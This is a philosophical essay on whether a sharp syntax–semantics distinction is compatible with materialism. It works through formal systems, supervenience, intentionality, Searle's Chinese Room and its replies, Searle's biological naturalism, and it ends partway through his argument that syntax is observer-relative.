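# Can syntax and semantics be sharply separated without giving up materialism?

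## What syntax, semantics and materialism are, and why they seem to conflict

Syntax is the form of signs and the rules for combining and transforming them, stated without mention of what the signs mean. Semantics is what signs or mental states mean, including what they refer to and when they are true. "Snow is white" and "Coal is white" have the same syntax, since each puts a noun, a verb and an adjective in the same order. They differ in semantics because the first is about snow and is true, while the second is about coal and is false. Materialism is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including facts about minds.

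Many philosophers and computer scientists sharply separate syntax from semantics. They hold that a system's syntax can be specified without mentioning its semantics, and that no syntactic facts settle a semantic fact. This view is hard to combine with materialism. Marks on paper, voltages in a chip and (perhaps) the firing of neurons all have a form, to which other physical things respond. If form is their only relevant physical feature, and form never settles meaning, materialism seems to leave nothing that could give them meaning. Yet people do mean things. Someone who says that five is odd, for example, is talking about a number.

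How sharp the conflict is depends on what the words cover, and both "syntax" and "semantics" cover several things.

### Three senses of "syntax"

In its most familiar sense, syntax is grammar, which determines which strings of signs belong to a language. English grammar allows "the dog barked" and excludes "dog the barked". The grammar of a logical language does the same, but its rules are completely explicit. It lists the basic signs and gives rules for building longer formulas from shorter ones, for instance that if φ and ψ are formulas, so is (φ ∨ ψ).

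"Syntax" can also mean proof rules, which govern what one may write down given what is already written. David Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, gives two versions of modus ponens. In the semantic version, if P is true and "if P then Q" is true, one infers that Q is true. In the syntactic version, given the strings "P" and "P ⇒ Q" as inputs, one outputs the string "Q". A clerk could follow the syntactic version without knowing what the arrow means.

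There is also the physical form of the tokens (the particular marks or voltages) that a machine responds to. Ellerman's example is a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes marks on a tape one square at a time. A row of n+1 ones on the tape stands for the number n. The machine runs to the right-hand end of the row, prints one more 1 and stops, so it turns n into n+1. Suppose the code changes so that a single 1 stands for one and two 1s stand for zero, while every other row stands for the same number as before. The same machine, with the same instructions and the same marks on the tape, now turns one into zero, zero into two, and two into three. Ellerman concludes that the machine computes either function only in combination with a way of reading the tape. The example is persuasive about the machine and the tape, but it deliberately leaves out everything else,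 such as what the machine is wired to and who built it for what purpose.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist writing in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), uses a wider notion of syntax that covers both grammar and proof. He borrows it from Charles Morris, who described syntactics as "the formal relation of signs to one another", setting aside both the objects they stand for and the people who use them. Rapaport then extends it to any things that have properties and are related to one another, so on his view neural networks have a syntax, and so does the world. This extension beyond grammar matters a good deal for the conflict with materialism.

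The philosopher Dale Jacquette denied that syntax free of all semantics exists. He argued that marks without meaning lack even borrowed meaning, and that people always interpret computer programs from outside. Rapaport agrees about the programs but keeps the idea of syntax without semantics. He illustrates it with a system whose marks are letters with subscripts, such as A₁, F₀ and F₂. The system has a dozen rules, one of which allows a step from F₂(A, B) to A. A reader can work out which strings the rules allow without noticing that F₀ behaves like "not" and F₂ like "and". This supports the first half of the bright line, at least for systems that somebody has written down.

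### Three senses of "semantics"

In logic, semantics means interpretation in a model. Logicians choose a non-empty set of things, the domain, and assign a member of it to each name, a function on it to each function sign, and a property or relation to each predicate. Every sentence is then true or false. For example, if the domain is cities, *a* names Vienna and *F* stands for lying on the Danube, then *F(a)* is true. If *a* names Madrid instead, *F(a)* is false. Both interpretations are allowed, because an interpretation in this sense is a stipulation, and anyone may stipulate a different one.

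Truth and reference for words in use differ from truth and reference under an interpretation that a logician assigns. English speakers use "Vienna" for a city in Austria, even if a logician assigns the word to Madrid. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations, defines which sentences are true under a given assignment, but it doesn't explain what makes one assignment the correct one for a community's words.

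Finally, thoughts have content, which is what a particular belief, hope or fear is about. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry describes a common view that sentences get their intentionality from thoughts. On this view, ink on a page is about Vienna because people use it to express thoughts about Vienna. Philosophers call intentionality derived if it comes from something else in this way, and original if it doesn't. Ellerman gives the example of a coffee cup: a symbol for the cup needs someone to interpret it as being about the cup, while a thought of the cup is already about it.

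The puzzle over materialism mainly concerns reference and content. Logicians can stipulate interpretations in a model, and explaining why they can do so requires nothing immaterial. But the distinction between syntax and semantics is exact in the formal case, so that is the best place to see what the distinction amounts to.

### A formal system with two readings

Douglas Hofstadter, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, invented a tiny formal system for this purpose, the pq-system. Its only signs are `p`, `q` and the hyphen. It has one axiom schema, a pattern that yields infinitely many axioms, and one rule:

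- **Axiom schema:** whenever x is a string of hyphens, `x p - q x -` is an axiom.
- **Rule:** whenever x, y and z are strings of hyphens and `x p y q z` is a theorem, `x p y - q z -` is a theorem too.

(The spaces are only for legibility.) We can derive `--p---q-----` by starting from the axiom in which x is two hyphens and applying the rule twice. Each application adds one hyphen before the `q` and one at the end.

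| String | Where it comes from | With p as "plus", q as "equals" | With p as "equals", q as "taken from" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | axiom | 2 plus 1 equals 3 | 2 equals 1 taken from 3 |
| `--p--q----` | rule | 2 plus 2 equals 4 | 2 equals 2 taken from 4 |
| `--p---q-----` | rule | 2 plus 3 equals 5 | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |

The derivation doesn't use the concept of number. A person or a machine could carry it out without counting, just by copying and appending hyphens. Both readings make every theorem true, but they give the letter `p` different meanings, and the schema and the rule fit both equally well.

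Form does rule out some readings. If `p` meant "times", the last line would mean that 2 times 3 equals 5, which is false. In Hofstadter's view, meaning arises when people perceive an isomorphism, a part-by-part match between the theorems and some range of truths, and once they have found one, the signs can hardly avoid taking on meaning. A defender of a sharp separation can accept this and reply that the table shows two such matches, and the rules fit both. A critic can answer that both readings express the same arithmetical relation among 2, 3 and 5, so perhaps the form does fix that relation and leaves open only which sign carries which part of it. Both points seem right, and much of the later argument about meaning is about whether fixing a structure is enough to fix meaning.

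A reading can also mislead people about which strings are theorems. Under the first reading, `--p--p-q-----` looks like a theorem, since 2 plus 2 plus 1 is 5. It is not one, because every axiom contains exactly one `p` and the rule never adds another.

### How far form tracks truth

A sentence φ is *derivable* from premises Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ, when it has a proof from them, which is a finite sequence of formulas that ends with φ and in which each formula is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. The premises *entail* φ, written Γ ⊨ φ, when every interpretation that makes all the premises true also makes φ true. Checking a derivation means inspecting a finite list of marks, while entailment concerns all interpretations, of which there are infinitely many.

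A system is *sound* if everything derivable in it is true or, for a system of pure logic, if derivable conclusions are always entailed. The pq-system is sound on the "plus" reading. Every axiom has the form x + 1 = x + 1, which is true, and the rule adds one to both sides of an equation, which preserves truth, so no theorem is false. Soundness is what makes formal proof useful, because someone who attends only to form in a sound system will not be led from truth to falsehood. But the proof of soundness had to mention addition, so someone who looks only at the marks cannot even state that the rule preserves truth.

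*Completeness* is the converse: everything true, or everything entailed, is derivable. The pq-system is complete for sums of two positive whole numbers, because any true x + y = z can be derived by starting from the axiom for x and applying the rule y − 1 times. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not" and "and", is complete too. For this logic, derivability and entailment pick out exactly the same conclusions. Ellerman argues that this does not make entailment a syntactic notion, since with only one notion "there would have been no equivalence to prove". Two descriptions can fit the same things and still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do. This argument seems correct, but it also helps the materialist, who needs physical facts to fix the semantic ones and does not need physical and semantic descriptions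 to mean the same.

An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the hope, associated with the mathematician David Hilbert, that manipulating signs by rule could yield every mathematical truth and never a falsehood. Gödel's incompleteness theorem ended that hope in 1931. In any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list, some sentence that is true of the ordinary whole numbers cannot be derived. As Ellerman stresses, the theorem does not provide one truth that no such system can derive. Adding the missing sentence as an axiom makes it derivable, but the enlarged system has an underivable truth of its own. So the theorem gives no example of a truth that people can reach and rule-following cannot. Ellerman therefore thinks the theorem is irrelevant to telling minds from machines, and the completeness theorem already gives him the distinction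 he wants.

Logic can be complete while arithmetic is incomplete because the axioms of arithmetic have *unintended models*. Let G be the true sentence that one cannot derive from these axioms. By the completeness theorem, they do not entail G, so some interpretation makes all the axioms true and G false. That interpretation cannot be the ordinary numbers, where G is true. It must be a structure that starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also contains objects that come after all of these.

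Stronger first-order axioms would not rule out unintended interpretations of arithmetic. Suppose we took as axioms every truth about the ordinary numbers that first-order logic can express, a list no computer program could generate. Suppose we then added a new name *c* and the infinite series of sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. Any finite selection from all these sentences can be true together if *c* names a large enough number. The compactness theorem then guarantees an interpretation in which all of them are true at once, and in it *c* names something that is not an ordinary number. So even the complete set of first-order truths about arithmetic does not determine that they are about the ordinary numbers. Mathematicians can exclude the extra objects by using second-order logic, whose sentences generalise over all properties of numbers as well as over numbers,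 but critics reply that the phrase "all properties" also needs an interpretation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later argued that ordinary words and thoughts have the same indeterminacy.

### What materialism requires

Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "physicalism" into philosophy in the 1930s, and some writers prefer it to "materialism" because physics studies forces as well as matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) entry uses the two words interchangeably, as many philosophers now do, and the difference between them doesn't affect the question here.

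Philosophers usually make materialism precise in terms of *supervenience*. One kind of fact supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. David Lewis's example is a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two pictures with dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry. In materialism, the physical facts correspond to the dots. If materialism is true of our world, then any possible world that is an exact physical duplicate of ours is also the same in every other respect, including its thoughts, laws and prices.

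The definition needs repair because it excludes a world physically like ours that also contains a ghost with no effects on anything, and materialists need not think such a world impossible. Frank Jackson's remedy, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* entry discusses, is to compare our world only with minimal physical duplicates, worlds with the same physical facts and nothing added. A more serious complaint is that supervenience is too weak. A dualist could hold that mental facts are wholly distinct from physical ones but necessitated by them, which satisfies the definition but is not materialism. So every materialist must accept supervenience, but most also believe something stronger. Supervenience is still enough for stating the conflict with the bright line, because if meaning fails to supervene on the physical, stronger forms of materialism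 fail too.

The definition compares whole worlds rather than individual brains or machines. It therefore allows two physically identical brains to differ in what their owners are thinking about, provided there is some physical difference elsewhere, in the surroundings or in the past. Similarly, a perfect counterfeit may match a genuine banknote molecule for molecule and differ only in where it was printed. The Stanford entry's example is the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. No physical object seems to be identical with the court, and nobody expects to find its authority over lower courts by examining the building. A materialist can say that this authority supervenes on many physical facts about people, documents and behaviour. The earlier version of the entry states that materialism leaves open how far mental states depend on the environment. People who ask how a meaning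 could be "in" a lump of matter often miss that materialism does not require it to be there.

### Thinking of what does not exist

Intentionality makes the problem look harder than the banknote does. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano put it at the centre of the philosophy of mind in 1874, when he claimed that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. He called this feature "intentional inexistence", and scholars still dispute whether he meant that the object exists in the mind, that it may not exist, or both. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later accepted, in a middle phase, that the object may lie outside consciousness and may be real or nonexistent.

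Brentano described the difficulty in a 1911 appendix. If one thing is larger than another, both exist, and if one event causes another, both occur. But when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist while the object "need not exist at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality notes that Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, whereas a person can love Anna Karenina or admire Sherlock Holmes, though neither exists. Brentano wondered whether thinking of something was a relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

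Brentano's observation counts against one simple materialist theory, that to think of a thing is just to stand in some physical relation to it, such as causal contact, since nobody has been in causal contact with Holmes. But it does not show that the physical facts leave open what a thought is about. Sentences can also be about Holmes, and they are not mental, though Brentano's defenders will say that sentences get their aboutness from minds. And a mental state might get its content from its parts, or from physical relations to other things, such as books and conversations. The observation does not settle whether any such account works.

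In 1960, W. V. Quine presented the issue as a dilemma. He agreed with Roderick Chisholm that no one can translate talk of beliefs and meanings into talk that avoids such notions. So one must either accept that talk as indispensable and give up a physicalist picture of what exists, or keep physicalism and treat the talk as baseless. The choice is less forced than Quine made it sound, because materialism as supervenience doesn't require that everything we say be translatable into the language of physics. Nobody can translate "the court has authority over lower courts" into that language either, and few conclude that the court is immaterial or fictional.

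Not all materialists are troubled by this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism reports that most philosophers consider consciousness a more serious threat, and that David Chalmers calls intentionality a problem and conscious experience a mystery.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

A sharp separation between syntax and semantics makes meaning a more specific threat to materialism than Quine's dilemma did, because it adds a reason to expect that physical facts don't determine meaning.

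1. Some meaning is determinate: some words or thoughts mean one thing rather than another, as a matter of fact.
2. Materialism is true.
3. The only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic.
4. Syntactic facts never fix meaning.

Some facts *fix* another fact if every possible world that matches ours in the former also matches it in the latter. Claim 3 then means that if the physical facts fix a meaning, the syntactic facts among them fix it on their own. The contradiction follows in four steps.

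- By claim 1 there is at least one determinate fact about meaning. Call it M. It might be the fact that a certain child, doing sums, means addition by "plus" and not some other operation.
- By claim 2 the physical facts fix every fact, so they fix M.
- By claim 3 the syntactic facts alone fix M.
- By claim 4 the syntactic facts do not fix M.

The last two lines contradict each other, so at least one claim is false. Step two uses only supervenience, the part of materialism that all materialists share. Rejecting any single claim breaks the proof, so no two claims conflict on their own. In particular, claims 2 and 4 are compatible, because a materialist can hold that syntax never yields meaning as long as some other physical facts do.

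Each claim has people who reject it.

- Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland drop claim 1, since they deny that beliefs and desires, the states that are supposed to have determinate content, are real.
- James Ross drops claim 2, because he holds that some human thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be.
- John Searle, known for his argument that handling symbols by rule is not enough for meaning, drops claim 3. In a 2010 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* entry reproduces, he credits the "biologically specific powers of the brain" with causing cognition. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan drop the same claim in favour of information and biological function.
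- Rapaport drops claim 4, arguing that semantics is nothing but syntax and that the right manipulation of symbols suffices for understanding a language.

Quine's dilemma offered only the first two ways out. Most materialists who believe in meaning have taken one of the other two, and which one a theory takes can depend on what counts as syntax. For example, someone who says that a word's meaning is its functional role, the pattern of causes, effects and inferences it takes part in, rejects claim 4 if that pattern counts as syntax and claim 3 if it does not.

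That flexibility weakens the argument against materialism. If "syntactic" covers only grammar, proof rules and the shapes of tokens, then the pq-system and unintended models support claim 4, at least for formal languages. But claim 3 then becomes the thesis that what causes a token, what the machine is connected to and how it came to exist make no difference to what the token means. Ellerman's Turing machine gives no reason to believe that, because the example sets all those facts aside at the start. If "syntactic" instead covers any property or relation, as it does for Rapaport, then claim 3 is trivially true, since every physical fact is syntactic. But claim 4 then becomes the thesis that no physical fact could fix a meaning, and the results from logic don't establish that, because they concern only what relations among signs leave open. The argument therefore threatens materialism only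 if both claims are believable in the same sense of "syntactic".

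## Searle's argument that handling symbols by rule is not enough for meaning

The best-known defence of claim 4, that syntactic facts never fix meaning, is a thought experiment about a man in a locked room. The philosopher John Searle devised it in response to computer programs of the 1970s, especially one that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. People can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it held a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

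In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) attacked enthusiasts' claims that a computer programmed to answer questions about a story literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand it. He called the view behind these claims strong AI, which holds that a computer has a mind simply because it runs the right program. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

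### The room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols across batches by shape alone and to choose which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "the program". In time the rules become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

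The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and to them his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since the man in the room does everything that a computer running the Chinese program does, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He is more cautious about whether programs play any part in how people understand their own language. He says the example suggests that they don't, but grants that he has not proved this.

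### Three axioms

Searle later turned the thought experiment into a short deductive argument, and in January 1990 he presented it to the readers of Scientific American. The writer Mark Rosenfelder, in *Understanding the Chinese Room*, a hostile commentary, reproduces its axioms, which amount to this:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics."

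Searle concludes that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. That is, having a meaning doesn't consist in having a syntax, and something could have the syntax without the meaning.

There are two different reasons for believing axiom 3. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on the 1990 article, treats it as a truth of logic, because one syntactic system allows infinitely many interpretations. The pq-system, which has two readings, is a small example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead presents the Chinese Room as the support for the axiom.

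Searle's argument gets little support from the fact that the symbols of a formal system have no meaning until someone assigns one. Logicians define those symbols that way, but nobody has defined the voltages in a computer or the firing of neurons as meaningless. Rules on paper fit several interpretations, but a physical system following those rules might have features that select one of them.

### Recipes and cakes

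David Chalmers made a related point in 1996 with a parody, which the Stanford entry retells. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This conclusion is absurd. A recipe in a book isn't crumbly, but the premises don't cover what happens when someone follows it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) similarly observed in *Fast Thinking* that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2. Believers in strong AI claim only that a *running* program could have a mind.

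Searle has a reply that the parody doesn't affect. A recipe specifies flour and butter, which make the cake crumbly, but a program doesn't specify any particular material. It can run on water pipes, wind machines or, in an example Searle takes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If one machine's materials add something useful, that benefit doesn't come from the program, since another machine could run the same program without them. Searle says the formal properties guarantee only the power to "produce the next stage of the formalism" when the machine is running.

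This is a good reply, but it changes what axiom 3 has to mean. Machines that run the same program share more than a description. They share a causal organisation, in which each state brings about the next and would have brought about a different one if the input had been different. Marks on paper have no such organisation. (Searle later denied that syntax is a physical feature of machines at all.)

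Searle's axiom 3 says that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. If the axiom is about abstract programs, it is true, but it implies only that a program that isn't running has no mind. If it is about running machines, it is the much stronger claim that no causal organisation, however complex, is enough for meaning. Logic alone doesn't establish this claim, so Searle needs the Chinese room to support it. The man in the room is at least a running machine, and the question is whether his ignorance of Chinese shows that nothing there understands it.

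### Who might understand Chinese

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't know either.

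That inference has a gap. The Stanford entry cites the philosopher Jack Copeland, who points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. The catcher usually can't solve a tensor equation. So a part of a person can do something the person can't, and the same might be true of understanding Chinese.

David Cole, another philosopher, developed the idea with examples. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers won't describe Searle's height, breakfast or politics, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. A single program might also answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, giving a different life story in each language and denying in each that it knows the other. If these conversations involve any understanding, it seems to belong to someone other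 than the man who follows the rules. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

Searle considered the possibility of a separate Chinese subsystem inside the man. The English subsystem, he said, knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether anything else knows more. Searle does better when he asks why anyone should believe in a second mind. The only evidence for it is that the answers are good, and the example was meant to show that good answers aren't enough for understanding. The room therefore refutes the thesis that whoever runs the right program thereby understands, but not the thesis that running it produces understanding in something.

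Rosenfelder adds that a successful explanation of understanding would have to mention parts that don't understand. Otherwise it would move the problem to whichever part does. So we should expect any system that understands, including a brain, to have parts that don't. He also thinks that Searle's ledger makes the program look far too small. If each of ten billion neurons needed a three-line rule, the rules would fill 200,000 volumes of a thousand pages each. Rosenfelder now puts the number of neurons at 86 billion, so the rules would fill several times as many volumes. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what a program that large could do.

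### Cameras, pipes and magnets

Other critics agree that the room lacks understanding and propose to add what is missing. In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers as well as exchange symbols about them. Searle first replies that these critics have admitted that thinking isn't only handling symbols, because they have added causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the legs. He knows none of this and follows his rules as before.

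The first observation is correct, but it should not worry a materialist, who can keep claim 4 and drop claim 3, that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic. The second is less convincing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal link between its symbols and the world, and that his failure doesn't show that every link would fail. Also, if a symbol means hamburgers because of its connection with hamburgers, nobody inside the machine needs to know about that connection.

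In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by having the man open and close valves in an enormous system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. He says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the "formal shadow" of the brain's activity and leaves out its power to produce meaning. Since the man only turns the valves, the example depends less on him than on our conviction that plumbing can't understand anything.

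Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked that sort of conviction in the same issue of Scientific American. They imagined a luminous room, in which someone waves a magnet to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the theory is false. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who endorses the analogy, explains that the waves are too slow for human eyes to see. He thinks Searle has likewise slowed down the computations of a mind until we no longer recognise them as understanding. The Churchlands themselves agree that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese. They think it computes in the wrong way, because brains transform patterns of activity across many neurons and don't follow rules for sentence-like symbols.

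Searle answered the luminous room analogy by saying that the physics of light is a causal account of physical properties, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers beyond producing the next step of the program. This answer works for symbols in the abstract, but a running machine has physical powers just as a magnet does. Searle could instead have objected that physicists had good reason to believe Maxwell, whose equations predicted waves travelling at the measured speed of light, whereas nobody has derived meaning from computation in a comparable way. The luminous room gives us a reason to distrust our intuitions about the Chinese Room, but no independent reason to think that computation produces understanding.

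### Meaning as a product of biology

Searle has never thought that the Chinese room shows minds to be immaterial. He says that a machine could obviously think, since we are such machines, and that an artificial one could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Whether Martians with a different chemistry could have minds is, for him, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. But he sees no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, just as no one expects a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar or a simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet.

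He calls his position biological naturalism. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2008, first published in 2002), he says that neurons cause all our mental phenomena, and that these phenomena are higher-level features of the brain. In the same way, the behaviour of molecules makes a block of metal solid, and solidity is a feature of the whole block. So when he drops claim 3, the physical facts he puts in place of syntax are facts about what brains do.

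This view depends on a distinction between original and derived intentionality, because computers seem to produce meaningful output all the time. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the machine may print "4". In Searle's view, the printed sign means four only because people use it that way, and the computer's apparent intentionality exists entirely in the minds of its programmers and users. Similarly, we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature because it is a tool that serves our purposes. A belief, by contrast, is defined by its content, including the conditions under which it is true. The belief that it is raining has no particular shape, since people can express it in many languages. Searle later held that original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious.

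The distinction may leave out a possibility. The Stanford entry gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is a photograph of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes it for someone else. It seems to owe this to its causal history, and neither to an interpreter nor to any consciousness of its own. If so, a machine's states might be about things without being conscious and without borrowing their aboutness from users. (Dennett rejects the distinction altogether, because he thinks all intentionality is derived.)

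Searle was surprised at how many AI researchers were shocked by the idea that minds might depend on the chemistry of brains. He thought *they* were the dualists. On their view the mind is a program that could run on an electronic machine, "a Cartesian mental substance, or a Hegelian world spirit", so it has no essential connection with any kind of matter. He therefore resents the suspicion that anyone who denies that minds are programs must believe in souls. Rosenfelder voices that suspicion when he says he can't see how a brain controlling a body differs from a computer controlling a robot, unless people have souls.

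Searle is right that a materialist can say thinking depends on the right materials, as magnetism does. His accusation that his opponents are dualists is weaker. People can build clocks from springs, quartz or dripping water, but timekeeping still requires matter.

### The charge of property dualism

A more serious accusation is that Searle is a property dualist in all but name. Property dualists believe that there are no souls, but that brains have mental properties in addition to their physical ones. Many philosophers have concluded that Searle's view amounts to this because he holds that consciousness can't be reduced to anything physical.

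His reply in the 2002 paper (published in Portuguese as *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades*, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of reduction. A phenomenon is causally reducible if lower-level processes explain all its features and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. It is ontologically reducible if it is nothing but those processes. The solidity of a piston is reducible in both ways. Consciousness is reducible only causally, because it exists only as experienced by a person or animal, while neurons exist whether or not anyone experiences them. Yet Searle denies that consciousness is something "over and above" the neurons. He considers it a state of the brain, as solidity is a state of water. It still has effects, just as a piston's solidity does. That solidity has no powers beyond those of the piston's molecules, but a piston made of butter would not work. Searle's discussion is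 about consciousness, but he expects the same to hold for intentionality.

Dmytro Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that the piston comparison confuses causing something with constituting it. A piston's solidity consists in its molecules being arranged and bound together in a certain way, so the solidity can do what the molecules do. If consciousness can't be reduced to neurons in this way, then neurons produce it as something distinct, and consciousness does not do what the neurons do. Sepetyi compares this to a red-haired weightlifter, whose strength doesn't give the red hair the power to lift weights. He also notes that in 2001 Searle accepted a self that is neither the body nor a sequence of experiences, which takes Searle some way towards substance dualism as well.

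The objection matters because materialism requires thoughts to supervene on the physical. Property dualists can agree that, given our laws of nature, the same brain state always causes the same mental state. But if neurons only cause thoughts, there may be a possible world with the same neurons and no thoughts. Searle would then have given up claim 2 as well as claim 3.

Whether he does so depends on what he means by "irreducible", which he seems to use in two senses. At one point in the paper he means that a complete description of the brain's objective features would not be a description of its subjective ones. A materialist can accept that, because it is only a difference between descriptions. Elsewhere he gives consciousness a different way of existing, which suggests that there really are two things. This may be why critics attack him from both sides. *Searle on consciousness and dualism*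 argues that he is a reductionist after all and therefore fails to account for subjective experience, while *How can Searle avoid property dualism?* finds that he needs an additional argument to hold a position between dualism and materialism. In the first sense of "irreducible", his position is consistent with materialism but not much of an alternative to it.

### What the brain's causal powers explain

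Even if Searle is a materialist, his account of meaning depends on the "causal powers" of the brain, and he doesn't say what these are. Dennett begins his criticism by distinguishing two things a brain might produce, mental states with content and control of fast, intelligent behaviour. Searle claims that no program by itself could produce mental states with content. Dennett thinks it quite possible that no electronic computer could produce the control, for reasons that have nothing to do with syntax and semantics.

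Dennett's reason is speed. A machine made of beer cans and string could run the same program as another machine a million times faster, and so compute the same function, but only the faster one could steer a body through the world. Brains do a huge number of things at once, and if molecules inside each neuron also process information, perhaps only living tissue could be fast enough. Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. Supercomputers have since passed that figure, so Dennett's suggestion looks less plausible than it did in 1987. But it can at least be tested, because he says what the power is, why brains might have it, and how to find out whether chips have it too.

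The causal powers Searle describes are much harder to test. He told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant" to whether something has a mind, and that a successful robot might be a complete zombie, with no mind at all. If surgeons opened your head and found silicon chips, then by Searle's account only you would learn that silicon can produce thoughts, because only you know that you have them. Dennett asks how Searle can then be sure that all human brains produce meaning, since left-handed people's brains might only mimic it.

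The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar objection in 1980. He imagined a surgeon replacing someone's brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, the person would go on talking as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when that would happen or how anyone could tell. Evolution raises another puzzle, because natural selection acts on what organisms do and so couldn't favour real understanding over a perfect imitation. Searle can answer this one, since understanding may have been the way that creatures made of cells were able to produce the behaviour.

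Searle can claim that brains produce meaning without knowing how they do it, just as people knew that livers made bile before they knew how. But people could collect bile and examine it, and they could have checked whether an artificial liver made any. Searle says that whether other materials could produce meaning is an empirical question, but he doesn't say what evidence would answer it. Dennett thinks Searle's real subject is consciousness, not semantics. That fits the thought experiment, which is persuasive largely because the man is aware that the symbols mean nothing to him.

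If Dennett is right about that, even a complete theory of how neurons cause consciousness might not explain determinate meaning. A child's brain has the power to cause thoughts, but that doesn't explain why it causes a thought about addition when the child says "plus". Searle drops claim 3 without saying which physical facts, beyond the syntactic ones, give a thought one content rather than another.

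## Whether physical objects have a syntax of their own

According to claims 3 and 4, syntactic facts are physical facts. The symbols in a computer are voltages and the symbols in a book are ink. But syntax also depends on which marks count as the same symbol, and physical facts don't obviously determine that. A capital A and a small a have different shapes, yet readers of English count them as one letter. If things have a syntax only because someone reads them a certain way, then their syntax may already depend on meaning.

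### Searle's wall

In 1980 Searle assumed that computers have a syntax and denied only that syntax gives them a semantics. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he called that assumption a mistake and argued that syntax is "not intrinsic to physics".

Searle's argument starts from the definition of a computer. A Turing machine handles 0s and 1s, but a physical computer contains voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Water pipes or pebbles would do as well, and Pylyshyn even imagines pigeons that peck as a Turing machine. Supporters of the computational theory of mind find this no stranger than the fact that carburettors can be made of brass or steel. Searle thinks the comparison fails because a carburettor has to produce certain physical effects, which rules out pigeons, whereas a computer only needs states to which somebody can assign 0 and 1.

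He draws two separate conclusions. The first is that people can assign a syntax to anything. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs. The second conclusion is that syntax is relative to an observer. A physical state is a computational state only because some agent uses or interprets it as one.

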